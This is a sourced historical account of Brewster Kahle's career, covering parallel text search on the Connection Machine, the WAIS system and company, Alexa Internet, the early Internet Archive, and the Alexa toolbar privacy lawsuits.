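# Brewster Kahle's career, from MIT and Thinking Machines to the Internet Archive

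## MIT and text search on the Connection Machine, 1980 to 1989

Brewster Kahle (born 1960) is an American computer engineer and digital librarian. He is best known for founding the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, books, recordings and software, in 1996. Before that, he spent about ten years working on the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer, and on ways to search text with it.

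Kahle traces all of this to a conversation in 1980, when he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He told the story to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group where he was once a board member. A friend told him he was an idealist and a technologist, and asked him to describe a future that his technology would make better. He found the question extremely hard and came up with only two answers. One was to protect people's privacy, even though they would throw it away if given the chance. The other was to build a library of everything, a digital Library of Alexandria.

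The library seemed too obvious to Kahle, so he began with privacy and tried to make chips that would encrypt voice conversations. He could not make them cheaply enough for the people he wanted to help, but he did learn how to make chips. When he retold the story to Mooney (2026) in *Brewster Kahle Is a Creative Force*, he called the library "Plan B". He gave both accounts some forty-five years after the event, when he had run such a library for decades, so he may well have made the story neater over time.

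The chip-making part fits what others remember. Danny Hillis, a student of the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky at MIT, was designing a computer made of a great many small processors. In the Web of Stories oral history *How Thinking Machines started*, Hillis recalls hiring Kahle through MIT's undergraduate research programme to help design the chips. Kahle, who was studying artificial intelligence, graduated in 1982 and stayed with the project.

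Kahle and Hillis describe the Connection Machine's purpose differently. Kahle told EFF that the idea was a computer "large enough to go and search everything". In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), Hillis said he wanted it for artificial intelligence, both for simulating networks of neurons and for semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between concepts. The machine got its name from those connections. Searching documents seems to have been Kahle's emphasis more than Hillis's.

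### The Connection Machine

An ordinary computer of the time had one processor, which carried out one instruction after another. Many engineers doubted that adding processors would help much. They cited Amdahl's law, by which a job can never take less time than the part of it that has to run in sequence, however many processors share the rest. Hillis told Thiel that he came to disagree because of the brain, which uses many very slow components yet recognizes patterns that the computers of the day could not.

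DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, first paid for the work through MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. As the cost rose into the millions, Hillis came to think it "a little bit ridiculous" for a student to have so many people working for him. The project moved to a company, Thinking Machines Corporation, in 1983. The company first demonstrated the machine in May 1985, had a full-sized one running by November and put it on sale in April 1986.

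*Method for searching a database system including parallel processors*, a patent by Kahle and his colleague Craig Stanfill, describes hardware with 65,536 identical processors, sixteen on each of 4,096 chips. Each processor has 4,096 bits of memory, or 512 bytes, enough for perhaps eighty words of plain text. Its arithmetic unit takes in three bits at a time and puts out two.

A conventional front-end computer holds the program and passes each step to a controller, which broadcasts the instruction to all the processors. Each processor carries out the same instruction on its own data, an arrangement called SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data". A processor can skip a step if a one-bit flag inside it is off. A shared line combines the outputs of all the processors and carries the result back, so the front-end computer can detect in a single step whether any of them has output a 1.

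The processors pass messages to one another over a network in the shape of a sixteen-dimensional hypercube. Each processor has a number sixteen binary digits long and is linked to the processors whose numbers differ from its own in exactly one digit. Each step of a message's route changes one digit to match the destination's number, so a message can reach any of the 65,536 processors in at most sixteen steps.

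The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* and Thiel's *12D Hypercube* describe the network as having twelve dimensions instead. The two counts are consistent because twelve binary digits identify one of the 4,096 chips, and four more identify one of the sixteen processors on that chip. Only the first twelve dimensions needed wiring between chips.

### What Kahle designed, and who founded the company

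The patents are better evidence of Kahle's role than the biographies. *Method and apparatus for interconnecting processors in a hyper-dimensional array* (1989), which covers the wiring of the hypercube, lists Tamiko Thiel, Richard Clayton, Carl Feynman, Hillis and Kahle as inventors but does not divide the credit among them. Thiel, who was responsible for the machine's product design, writes in her account of the network that the hypercube was Hillis's idea and that she had to work out how to wire it. She had help from the physicist Richard Feynman, whose summer job at the company was to optimize message routing. Elsewhere, in *Connection Machines Legacy*, she calls Kahle the machine's lead engineer and says he helped shape its architecture for handling large amounts of data.

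Kahle's role in the text search work is clearer. He and Stanfill are the only inventors on the search patent, which dates from 25 June 1986, and they alone wrote the research paper on the same method.

The listed founders of Thinking Machines are Sheryl Handler, who became its chief executive, and Hillis. Kahle was not a founder, though many biographies say he helped found the company. EFF's note on him says he "helped launch" it, and LAist's *How do you create an internet archive of all human knowledge* says he helped start it in 1982, which is a year too early. Kahle himself used the word "founded" when describing his career for EFF, but in a 2002 interview excerpted by Bausch (2002), he called Thinking Machines "the first company I worked in". IT History Society's *Brewster Kahle* says only that he "joined" the team in 1983. The biographies that credit him with helping to found the company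 probably mean that he belonged to the MIT group from which it grew and led engineering on its first product.

### Searching text with 65,536 processors

The usual way to search a large text database in 1986 was through an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. The user joined words with AND and OR, and the computer compared the lists. Kahle and Stanfill complained mainly about the quality of the results, which they judged by two standard measures. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Joining words with OR raises recall and lowers precision, while AND does the reverse. Either way, the user has to guess which words the relevant documents use.

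Kahle and Stanfill preferred relevance feedback, in which the user marks some results as good or bad and the system builds a new query from the words in them. They did not invent the method; their patent cites a 1971 book by Gerard Salton, a leading researcher in information retrieval. A single matching word is weak evidence that a document is relevant, but only a highly relevant document will contain a large part of a list of several hundred words. Kahle and Stanfill held that queries of that length required checking every document against every word, and that this was impractical on the serial mainframes then in use. The Connection Machine could run these checks on all its processors at once.

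Each processor had only 512 bytes of memory, too little to hold the text itself, so Kahle and Stanfill used surrogate coding, a compact code borrowed from spelling-checker dictionaries. Programmers now call the same structure a Bloom filter. Each document gets one or more tables of 512 bits, initially all zero. A program drops trivial words such as "the" and picks out the noun phrases, which shrinks the text to about a third of its size. It then puts each remaining word through ten hash functions, fixed calculations that each turn the word into a number between 0 and 511, and sets the bits at those ten positions to 1. After fifteen to thirty words, the document continues in another table, preferably in a different processor. Six tables take up 3,072 of a processor's 4,096 bits and leave the rest as working space.

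To look for a word, the front-end computer finds the word's ten positions and broadcasts them. Every processor reads the bit at each position and combines the ten bits with a logical AND. If any bit is 0, the word is definitely absent from that table. If all ten are 1, the word is probably present, and the processor adds the word's points to a running score. The processors keep their scores while the front end repeats this for each remaining word in the query.

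To find the document with the highest score, the front-end computer first tests the leading binary digit of every score simultaneously. If any score has a 1 there, a signal comes back on the shared line, and every processor whose score has a 0 drops out. If there is no signal, all of them stay in. The computer then repeats the test on each following digit, and after the last one only the highest score remains. It records that document, sets its score to zero and repeats the procedure to find the runner-up. The number of steps depends on the number of digits in a score, not on the number of documents.

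The user began a search by typing a few words. The front-end computer, which kept the full text, handled that first query. The user then read some of the results and marked them good or bad, and the computer assembled a longer query from the marked documents. A word scored more if it occurred in many of the good documents, and rare words and words from headlines could get extra points. Words from bad documents counted against any document that contained them. The array then ran the new query, which was perhaps several hundred words long.

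The price of the compact code is the false match, in which other words happen to have set all ten bits. Its probability follows from the way the table fills. One hash function misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/512. Storing n words means 10n such chances, so the bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/512)^(10n). For an absent word to look present, ten bits must all be 1:

p = (1 − (1 − 1/512)^(10n))^10

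This gives a false-match rate of about 1 in a million for a table of fifteen words, about 1 in 100,000 for twenty words, and about 30 in 100,000 for thirty, the rates that Kahle and Stanfill report. A full machine holds six tables in each of 65,536 processors, or 393,216 in all. A one-word query therefore turns up about 0.4 false matches across the machine with fifteen words per table and about 116 with thirty, so doubling the text in memory produces more than 250 times as many errors.

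A hundred or so wrong answers would spoil a search for one rare name but do much less harm in relevance feedback. With a query of 200 words, a thirty-word table produces 0.06 false matches on average, which hardly affects a ranking where the good documents match dozens of words. The code suited long queries, which were the ones Kahle and Stanfill cared about.

### Fifteen gigabytes

Stanfill and Kahle published the method in December 1986 as *Parallel free-text search on the Connection Machine system*. The abstract had appeared that June in IRList Digest (1986), an e-mail newsletter for information retrieval researchers. Its main figure was a projection that a query of 20,000 terms on a 15-gigabyte database would take three minutes. The newsletter's editor, who had seen the paper, called the use of the machine interesting but noted that the experimental part was brief and considered only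 two queries. The nine references suggested to him that Stanfill and Kahle were new to information retrieval. Two queries are too few to establish the "significant improvement" in quality over Boolean search claimed in the abstract.

*Parallel computing in information retrieval* (MacFarlane, Robertson and McCann, 1997), a review of the field, gives an impressive reported time for a smaller collection: 50 milliseconds for a 200-term query on 112 megabytes of text. That is about as much text as the machine could take. Divided among 393,216 tables, 112 megabytes is about 285 characters each, or nearly fifty words, of which about sixteen remain after the cut to a third.

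But 15 gigabytes is more than 130 times as much. At the same rate of compression, the tables would fill over three gigabytes, about a hundred times the 32 megabytes of memory that all the processors had together. The tables would have to be stored on disk and read into memory in batches. The projected times also suggest this. MacFarlane and colleagues also quote an estimate of two minutes for a query of only 25 terms on the same 15 gigabytes. Eight hundred times as many terms added just one minute, so most of the time must have gone on something other than comparing words, probably reading from disk. Loading the tables in two minutes would require nearly 30 megabytes a second. The first Connection Machine could not have attempted this, because its input and output system arrived only with the next model, the CM-2.

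### The objections and the return to the index

Harold Stone criticized this weakness in *Parallel Querying of Large Databases* (1987). He used a simple model of the two kinds of machine to show that an ordinary serial computer with an index would often beat 65,536 processors. The serial computer reads only the small part of the database that the index points to, while the parallel one reads everything. Reading data is the bottleneck in a database machine, so faster processing does not necessarily help much. Stone also proposed a parallel method that used an inverted index.

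Salton and his colleague Chris Buckley were harsher. In 1988, in the journal that had published the original paper, they compared the method with serial alternatives and found no large gain in speed or quality. Their timings used theoretical figures for a Sun 3, an ordinary workstation. They also objected that the bit tables could not support proper word weighting, because a table records that a word occurs in a document but not how often or how prominently. The ranking methods that Salton's school had developed over 25 years depended on such weights. MacFarlane and colleagues found the overall verdict hard to assess because Salton and Buckley had preferred serial systems for "most existing text processing situations" without explaining which situations they meant. The reviewers also noted that the tables lose the positions of words, so nobody can use them to search for two words close together.

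Stanfill came to accept both main criticisms. In a later textbook chapter, *Parallel Information Retrieval Algorithms*, Stanfill concedes that for single queries, reading from disk takes far longer than searching, which in practice limits the bit tables to fairly small databases that fit in memory. One remedy was to collect a hundred queries and run them all on each batch of tables as it was read from disk. At 10 gigabytes, the hundred queries took 30 seconds in total. Stanfill writes that this "has not, in practice, proved an attractive search method".

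Thinking Machines turned to the inverted index instead. In 1989 Stanfill, Robert Thau and David Waltz described a parallel version of it. The lists for each word lie spread across the processors, one entry to a processor. When a query contains the word, all the processors holding its entries send points at the same moment to the scores of the documents concerned. Entries for other words play no part, and each entry can carry a weight, which answers Salton and Buckley. Stanfill's estimates for a ten-word query on a CM-2 with 65,536 processors show how the two methods compare:

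| Size of text | Bit tables, already in memory | Reading the bit tables from disk | Inverted index, already in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 0.04 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 gigabytes | 0.15 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 gigabytes | 1.3 seconds | 150 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 12.5 seconds | 1,500 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The bit tables were competitive with an index in memory, up to about a gigabyte, but much slower when read from disk. A related form of the index needed about 0.2 seconds to fetch the entries for one word, nearly all of it spent waiting for the disks to reach the right place. A ten-word search of 100 gigabytes would therefore take about two seconds with the index and 150 with the bit tables. The tables were easier to update, because adding a document meant appending a few more tables, whereas updating an index takes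 a lot of work. They also needed less space. MacFarlane and colleagues put the extra storage at about 10 percent of the text for codes of this kind and 50 to 300 percent for an index.

The company continued to defend its hardware. Stanfill, Thau and Waltz reported that a newer CM-2 ran 80 times as fast as a Sun 4 workstation, which the reviewers thought somewhat weakened Salton and Buckley's argument. This result is a less effective reply to Stone, because the company adopted an index in the same paper. MacFarlane and colleagues conclude that Stone "has been proved to be correct", because the parallel search systems that succeeded commercially, including one on the CM-2, used inverted files.

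Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, partly on DARPA contracts, and sold $65 million of hardware and software the next year. Then government orders fell, and the company filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Kahle had left in 1992. Ten years later, in the interview that Bausch excerpted, he said "we blew it" by building "the fastest computer in the world that very few people could program". He thought customers should be able to do more while thinking the way they always had. His next project, the text-search system WAIS, had begun inside the company in 1989.

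## WAIS and the first business of publishing on the Internet, 1989 to 1995

Wide Area Information Servers, or WAIS (pronounced "ways"), was a system for searching text databases on distant computers. Kahle and his colleagues at Thinking Machines began work on it in October 1989. John Brockman, who interviewed Kahle for Edge's *Digerati* (1996), writes that Kahle wanted to find out whether executives would use a computer to answer their own questions. Until then they had usually telephoned someone, or asked an assistant or a research librarian.

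Kahle led the team at Thinking Machines that wrote the search software, and three other companies joined the experiment. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, supplied business news and already ran a search service, DowQuest, on a Connection Machine. Apple Computer worked on the screen display and interviewed office professionals about how they used information. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG Peat Marwick provided executives and internal documents for them to search. Its chief information officer insisted on "no-algebra", which presumably ruled out queries built from AND and OR.

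According to Brockman, Kahle learned in 1990 that executives would search for themselves. Brockman doesn't say how many people used the system or how many searches they ran. WAIS Inc.'s *WAIS Bibliography* (1993) lists a report on the Peat Marwick trial, but that report's six authors include Kahle and a senior manager at Peat Marwick, so the finding comes from people with a stake in it.

### A market of servers

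Kahle hoped WAIS would be much more than an office tool. In *Wide Area Information Server Concepts*, a draft dated 3 November 1989, he described an open market in which anyone with "a personal computer, a phone, and some information" could publish. He credited the ideas to a long list of colleagues, including Hillis and Stanfill, and called himself their scribe.

The online services of the time were closed. A company such as CompuServe, which had 500,000 subscribers, provided the connection, the services and the billing, and anyone with information to sell had to make a deal with each company separately. One airline reservation program, for example, was on twenty such networks. Kahle compared these companies to the railroads, which relatively few people controlled, and wanted WAIS to be more like the highways, where a small business could start cheaply.

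Kahle expected many server owners to charge their users. They could bill users directly, take credit cards or use 900 numbers, for which the telephone company charged callers by the minute and typically kept half. He also worried about what spies on the network might learn from people's questions, a concern that goes back to his encryption project at MIT. He proposed that each server's directory entry include a public encryption key, so that users could send the server messages that nobody else could read. The account of the protocol that he and seven others published in 1994 does not cover security.

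### One search, step by step

In a 1993 speech, Kahle used the example of a user who wanted to know what the shoe company Reebok was doing in Hong Kong. Such a user, working on a desktop computer with a program called a client, first had to choose where to search. Thinking Machines ran a Directory of Servers, a WAIS database containing descriptions of the other databases. The user could search it for business news and pick a source from the results.

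The user then types the question in plain English. *WAIS over Z39.50-1988* (St. Pierre, Fullton and colleagues, 1994) describes how the client puts the words into a message without analyzing them and sends it to the server over the Internet. The message format came from Z39.50, a standard that let computers search library catalogs. Library programs usually translated a query into coded fields, such as author or title, and had to know which fields the server supported. WAIS added a type of query that held ordinary text, so a server's owner could improve its search method without requiring changes to the clients.

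The server compares the question with its documents. The simplest method in Kahle's 1989 draft was to count the words they had in common. The commercial server of 1993 also gave some words more weight and took account of phrases and words close together. The server then sends back a list with the best match first. Each entry has the document's headline, score, length and available formats, and an identifier that gives its location.

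To read an article, the user selects its headline, and the client sends a second request with the article's identifier and the format. For a long document, the client can request one piece at a time, such as the first 2,000 bytes. If the article is useful, the user can mark it and search for similar ones, which is called relevance feedback. The client then sends the typed words with the identifier of the article or of a single paragraph in it. The server discards each list of results immediately after sending it, so every request must contain all the information the server needs.

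Each WAIS server scaled its scores so that its best result got 1000, even if that document was a poor match. When a client combined lists from several servers, the scores could not be used to determine which server had the better answer. Kahle had foreseen a related problem in 1989. Server operators who wanted customers would have a strong incentive to inflate their scores. He suggested that the user's computer keep track of which servers overrated their answers and cut their scores by, for example, 30 percent.

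### Free software and a company

Thinking Machines released WAIS on the Internet in April 1991 and gave the software away. Kahle had argued in 1989 that the market needed a "critical mass" of users, which free or cheap software could attract. John Markoff reported in *For Shakespeare, Just Log On* (1991) that by July 1991 the system linked 150 universities to 40 sources, from medical data to Shakespeare's plays. Outsiders wrote many of the clients, including a US Geological Survey employee who wrote one for Windows and people at universities who wrote others.

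The dates given for WAIS Inc. differ because some writers mean the project, which began in 1989, and others mean the company. Livingston (2007), in *Founders at Work*, says Kahle left Thinking Machines in 1993 to start the company. That date is probably too late, because the author's note to Kahle's *Preserving the Internet* gives 1992, and *Computerworld* reported in August 1993 that he had founded the company "last year". The 1993 date may come from the company's product launch on 29 April 1993, when WAIS Inc. (1993) described itself as "a new company".

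The best evidence is a two-hour interview that Dave Marvit recorded on 28 November 1992 at WAIS Inc.'s first office, near Harvard Square in Cambridge. The company already had three full-time employees. Kahle put the video on the Internet Archive in 2005 under the name "untitled". Almost no one watched it for ten years, until a volunteer asked about it, as Scott recounts in *My Smarty-Smart Boss, 23 Years Ago*.

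Kahle told Marvit that a large government database held 15 gigabytes and that Thinking Machines could cut the time to search it from 24 hours to three minutes. The size and search time match those in his and Stanfill's 1986 projection. He put Dow Jones's database at 77 gigabytes and that of Dialog, an older search service, at close to a terabyte. He thought a connection of 56 kilobits a second was acceptable for WAIS. Such a connection could carry about 7,000 characters a second, or two or three pages of text, but pictures would have been slow to load.

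The two men also discussed advertising, privacy, open and proprietary protocols, and free services as a way to attract users. Marvit's list of topics gives Kahle's goal for WAIS as "The Wise Man on the Hill". This probably refers to the 1989 draft, in which Kahle imagined a large server, or "sage", that would learn from its many users which documents mattered and find connections between them.

The company moved to Menlo Park, California, and sold server software to publishers while free clients and servers remained available. The main product cost $15,000, and a version limited to 100 megabytes of text cost $10,000. Installation and training added $10,000, and the source code cost $40,000. Buyers got technical support, control over who could use a database, and records of each search that they could use to bill readers. Publishers did not need a Connection Machine because the software ran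 on ordinary Unix workstations, for which 16 megabytes of memory was recommended.

WAIS Inc.'s first customer was Perot Systems, Ross Perot's computer services company. Perot's 1992 presidential campaign used WAIS to connect its field offices with its headquarters. The Library of Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency were also early customers. Brockman lists later customers including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, the Government Printing Office, both houses of Congress and the White House. In a 1995 *BusinessWeek* article quoted by Elon University, Amy Cortese wrote that the server software could handle billing and registration and track advertisements.

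WAIS Inc. was small but profitable. Its *Board Meeting Agenda* (1994) shows a net profit of about $37,000 for the year to June 1994. Shareholders had put in only $25,000, and Kahle had lent the company nearly $49,000 more. For the following year, it forecast sales of $3.6 million and a pre-tax profit of almost $1 million. It planned to earn about a third of its revenue from services, including running servers for publishers in its own data center.

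### Was WAIS first?

The Internet Hall of Fame's *Brewster Kahle Invents First Internet Publishing System* (2012) credits Kahle with "the Internet's first publishing system", and History of Information's *Brewster Kahle and Henry Morris Introduce the WAIS System* makes the same claim. Hillis was more careful, telling Brockman that WAIS was the first "Net-searching engine" he knew of.

Archie, a search system from McGill University in Montreal, came out in 1990, some months before the first Internet release of WAIS. But Archie searched only the names of files on public archives, and *Wide Area Information Servers*, an early guide, explains that it could not search their contents. WAIS therefore has a reasonable claim to be the first widely used Internet system for searching the full text of documents on many independent servers. WebCrawler, an early search engine for the full text of Web pages,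 opened in 1994.

The claim about publishing is weaker. Gopher, a menu-based document system from the University of Minnesota, appeared in the same year as WAIS. Both had predecessors, including NetLib, which Kahle described in his 1989 draft. NetLib sent out free mathematical software in reply to e-mailed requests and handled about 10,000 requests a month in 1987.

WAIS Inc. has a better claim to being first as a business. Ted Leonsis, an executive at the online service America Online (AOL), told Brockman that it was the first company to understand that publishers would need databases and services to put their material online. Leonsis was not impartial, since AOL had recently bought the company, but few others were selling such tools in 1992.

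### Why the Web overtook it

The World Wide Web incorporated WAIS before replacing it. The Web's inventor, Berners-Lee, explained in *W.A.I.S*, an early Web page, that WAIS databases were part of the Web "by virtue of a gateway", a program that translated between the two systems. According to *WAIS* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, the standard for Web addresses also came to include a form beginning with "wais://". People with a Web browser could read linked pages, open Gopher menus and search WAIS databases, so they had little reason to keep a separate WAIS client.

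WAIS users also had to choose a database and think of a question before they saw anything, while Web users could start from any page and follow its links. Kahle knew the value of links, and in 1989 he described WAIS as in some sense "an attempt at a large-scale hypertext system", in which the computer would work out the links by comparing documents. He added that automatic methods would never replace links suggested by people, which were the kind the Web offered.

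The number of WAIS databases grew from 40 in July 1991 to about 400 in April 1993, but by March 1995 it was only a little over 500. St. Pierre and colleagues put the number of WAIS users at more than 50,000 in June 1994. In early 1995, according to the newsletter *The World Wide Web Wins*, more than 200,000 customers of one online service, Prodigy, signed up for Web access within two weeks.

WAIS Inc. adapted by helping publishers set up Web sites, as it had done earlier with Gopher, and its search software could work behind a Web page. But it still planned to license its own protocol to other companies, with ten deals planned for the year to June 1995.

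### The sale to AOL

AOL had begun as a closed service of the type Kahle criticized in 1989. It added access to Gopher and WAIS in 1994 after many requests from subscribers, according to The History of the Web's *AOL Pretends to be the Internet*. It also spent more than $160 million on technology companies in eighteen months, according to a 1995 *Wired* article quoted by Elon University. AOL bought WAIS Inc. in May 1995 for a reported $15 million, about four times the company's sales forecast for that year.

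Kahle joined AOL as an Internet strategist. He told Brockman that AOL had paid too little attention to the publishers who supplied its information, and that many of them were unhappy. With WAIS and an Internet connection, they could publish with their own tools and without a special deal with AOL. He thought the Internet had plenty of new technology and no revenue, while AOL had the opposite problem.

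By 1996 publishers had the open network that Kahle had proposed, mostly in the form of the Web, but they still had few ways to earn money from it. Kahle told Brockman that advertising had started to bring in some money, but that readers' subscription fees went to AOL and other companies that sold access. He suggested that these companies pay royalties to the people who made the Internet worth visiting.

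By January 1996, about seven months after buying WAIS Inc., AOL was arranging Kahle's departure. An unsigned draft letter from AOL about his departure is dated 4 January 1995, but it mentions the May 1995 purchase and sets a deadline of 23 January 1996, so the correct year must be 1996. In April 1996 he founded the Internet Archive, and he soon went into business again with Bruce Gilliat, a colleague from WAIS Inc.

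## Alexa Internet and the founding of the Internet Archive, 1996 to 2001

Kahle and Gilliat incorporated a company called "the Internet Archive" in California in April 1996. In May they renamed it Alexa Internet, after the ancient Library of Alexandria, and a new non-profit took the old name. These details come from audited accounts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (1999), a filing for investors. The shared name may explain why some biographies credit Gilliat with co-founding the Archive as well as Alexa.

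### A company and a charity

Kahle described the plan to Brockman in their 1996 interview for Edge. He wanted "a commercial-nonprofit combination". The company would be "extremely important in fueling the technology", and the non-profit would "actually hold the bits". He thought people would trust a non-profit because it would serve the public over a long period. He said he was giving it enough money to keep all donated data "alive forever".

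Kahle gave another reason in a November 1996 paper, reprinted in the Internet Archive's *Looking back on “Preserving the Internet” from 1996* (2025). Businesses might want exclusive access to the collection, so the data would go to a non-profit trust. Anyone who later bought the company would not get control of the library.

The company was part of Kahle's plan for the archive as well as a way to raise money. In *FAQ*, a 1996 magazine interview, he told Ritchel that he had two reasons for archiving the Internet. One was to show historians how the medium began. The other, "which we think is more important", was to build services that drew on the collection.

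The first money came from the sale of WAIS Inc. to AOL. Ritchel reports that Kahle spent at least $400,000 of the proceeds on the Internet Archive. Alexa's accounts show that a shareholder agreed to lend the company $400,000 in May 1996 and another $600,000 in July. If that shareholder was Kahle, as seems likely, the $400,000 Ritchel mentions probably went to Alexa rather than to the charity.

### Copying the whole Web

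AltaVista, the big search engine before Google, opened in December 1995. Kahle says a visit there persuaded him that one organization could copy the whole Web. In his interview with EFF, he recalled his amazement that a computer "the size of two Coke machines" held everything.

EBSCO's *Brewster Kahle* gives the size as five or six Coke machines and credits the visit with inspiring the Wayback Machine, which opened in 2001. Kahle's version of the timing is more convincing, because he was already using AltaVista as an example when he spoke to Ritchel in 1996. The size is less certain, because in 1997 he compared his own tape-storage robot to two Coke machines and may have merged two memories.

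Alexa, like AltaVista, collected web pages with a crawler. This program downloads a page, finds its links to pictures and other pages, downloads those, and repeats the process. It misses pages that publishers restrict and information that websites keep in databases.

Authors could also mark a file or a whole site as closed to crawlers. Kahle hoped this would postpone some of the legal and social problems. His 1996 paper gave the examples of a student who might want to take down pictures of a former boyfriend and a political candidate who might want to erase messages posted 15 years earlier. Kahle did not claim to know what the rules should be, but he argued for collecting the material anyway because nobody could recover it later.

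The paper estimated that the Web had 400,000 sites and 50 million pages. At an average of 30 kilobytes a page, that came to 1.5 terabytes. Hard disks cost $200 a gigabyte, so storing one copy on them would have cost about $300,000. A tape jukebox, in which a robot arm fetches the tapes, cost a tenth as much but took four minutes to find something that a disk could find in 15 milliseconds. Kahle therefore put a small amount of popular material on disk and the rest on tape.

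According to *Project Aims to Archive the Entire Internet* (MacLennan, 1996), Kahle and a staff of five had the text of the Web by June 1996, mostly because a crawler company had donated it. He wanted to copy the entire Internet, including pictures, by the end of the summer, but in November he had 600 gigabytes and did not expect to complete a first snapshot until 1997.

Nobody had good measurements of how fast the Web was changing. Times Higher Education's *US starts archive of whole Web* reported in 1996 that the average Web object lasted 44 days, while Kahle's paper gave 75 days for a page. The paper also estimated that 600 of the Web's 1,500 gigabytes, or 40 percent, changed every month. A year later Kahle estimated the change at "something like 1 percent each week".

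### The 1996 election

The Archive's first major partner was the Smithsonian Institution. They collected websites from the 1996 presidential election, when politicians were only beginning to use the Web to reach voters. Kahle told Brockman that the aim was to see how the Web affected politics. He had also acquired several sites that had already gone offline.

The Smithsonian's National Museum of American History showed the sites on a personal computer in its exhibition on campaigns, beside campaign buttons from the 1800s. "The big Smithsonian was working with this new little Internet Archive," Kahle recalls in Internet Archive's *Web Archive 96* (2025). He had expected the display to last only from the election to the inauguration, but the Internet Archive says it ran from 1996 to 2000. David Allison of the Smithsonian thought that saving the sites might be equivalent to saving videotapes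 of early television campaign advertisements.

### The toolbar

Alexa's product was a free toolbar for Web browsers. As Kahle described it to the interviewer David Sims in July 1997, the toolbar sat at the bottom of the screen and exchanged information with the browser and Alexa's databases. When the user opened a page, it displayed facts about the site, such as who was behind it, how often it changed, how popular it was and whether there were any security warnings.

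Alexa also suggested where to go next. Kahle called the paths of other users the "Holy Grail". Some people had already searched through the search engines and directories to find good sites, and he wanted later visitors to benefit from that work. Livingston calls the method collaborative filtering, which means recommending what people with similar behavior have chosen. Kahle's 1996 paper had praised the company Firefly for recommending music and films this way.

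At first, Alexa had few users whose paths it could learn from, so it based its suggestions on the links between sites, the content of their pages and the judgment of its editors.

The toolbar also had a feature called the "404 Killer", named after the error message for a missing page. If a page had vanished from the Web, the toolbar could retrieve a copy from the collection of saved pages. Kahle compared such pages to out-of-print books, which readers expect to find in a library.

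Alexa took in $372,159 in 1998, its first year with any revenue, mostly from banner advertisements on the toolbar. About 27 percent of that came from barter, in which Alexa exchanged advertising for goods or services. It lost almost $4.5 million that year and spent more on sales and marketing than on research and development. Investors covered the losses and so funded the technology for the Archive in these years. A corporate investor bought preferred stock in May 1997, and that purchase and a related warrant brought in about $9.9 million by the end of 1998.

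### From 2 terabytes to 40

Kahle told Sims that the Web had about 640,000 sites in July 1997 and that a copy of all its pages took up about 2 terabytes. He said the number of sites was doubling about every six months. His own estimate from the previous November was 400,000, which suggests that the number was doubling closer to once a year.

Every two months Alexa took a snapshot of the Web and donated the tapes to the Archive, according to MIT Technology Review's *Internet Artifacts* (1999). The Archive kept its collection on two machines in different places. By May 1999 the collection held more than 13 terabytes. A Library of Congress notice from about mid-2001, a few months before the Wayback Machine opened, put it at more than 40 terabytes.

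The collection had grown twentyfold since 1997, more than the Web itself, because the original 2 terabytes were one copy of the Web and the 40 terabytes included many copies of the same sites made over five years. Kahle liked to compare the collection with the text of all the books in the Library of Congress, which he put at 20 terabytes. The Archive passed that size sometime between 1999 and 2001.

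### The sale to Amazon

Amazon agreed to buy Alexa on 24 April 1999 for $250 million in Amazon stock, about 670 times Alexa's revenue for the previous year. Amazon announced the deal together with two other acquisitions, and the three were worth about $645 million in total. The price for Alexa came to about $9 a share, counting options, compared with the roughly 94 cents a share that the corporate investor had paid.

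Amazon's *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (1999) names Kahle personally as a party to the deal. The sellers pledged $37.5 million of their new shares as security against later claims by Amazon, and Gilliat represented them in such claims. Alexa's new board had five members, including Kahle and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Kahle remained Alexa's chief executive, so he was running both an Amazon subsidiary and the Archive.

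The sale did not include the Archive. The non-profit was not a party to the agreement, in which Alexa declared that it had never owned or controlled another corporation. The Archive kept the tapes it already had, as Kahle had intended in 1996. However, it still depended on Alexa for new pages, and Alexa's crawling now depended on Amazon.

### Privacy

To show facts about a page, the toolbar had to report to Alexa's computers which page the user was reading. Kahle had worried about such information since before WAIS, for which he had proposed encrypted queries. He told Brockman in 1996 that information about people's wants and habits would "get even more dangerous" as computers recorded more of their activity, and that it needed protective laws. He also expected this information to help people find things. When Sims asked him about tracking users, he replied, "we don't care who they were".

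Late in 1999 Richard Smith, an Internet consultant in Massachusetts, examined what Alexa's toolbar and zBubbles, a comparison-shopping program, sent back. *Iffy Privacy Practices At Amazon* (Hopper, 2001) reported that Smith found they had transmitted his browsing habits, address, phone number and e-mail address. The privacy statements for both products had promised that the information was anonymous.

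Smith complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He told The Stranger that the two programs had the worst privacy problems "by far" of any he had investigated. The problems probably arose because Web addresses sometimes contain what a person has typed into a form, so a list of addresses can include names and phone numbers.

By February 2000 Alexa faced two class-action lawsuits and an informal FTC inquiry, according to Computerworld's *Amazon, Subsidiary Face Privacy Lawsuits, FTC*. One plaintiff, Joel Newby, alleged that Alexa's toolbar had a "secret information gathering capacity" that tracked his Internet use and passed personal data to Amazon. Amazon and Alexa said the charges had no merit.

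They settled in April 2001 without admitting wrongdoing. According to Chief Marketer's *Amazon.com Unit Reaches Settlement in Privacy Lawsuit*, Alexa would delete potentially identifying information and pay up to $40 to each class member whose details were in its database, up to a total of $1.9 million. That total would cover full payments to 47,500 people. BLB&G's *Amazon.com/Alexa Internet Privacy Litigation*, a law firm's summary of the case, calls the settlement one of the first over Internet privacy.

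On 25 May 2001, Federal Trade Commission staff wrote to Amazon's lawyers that some of Amazon's and Alexa's practices "likely were deceptive" in violation of federal law. They recommended no action because zBubbles had closed and Alexa had rewritten its privacy policy. Alexa now disclosed that it sometimes collected personal information, but said it did not try to identify users. The staff could still reopen the matter.

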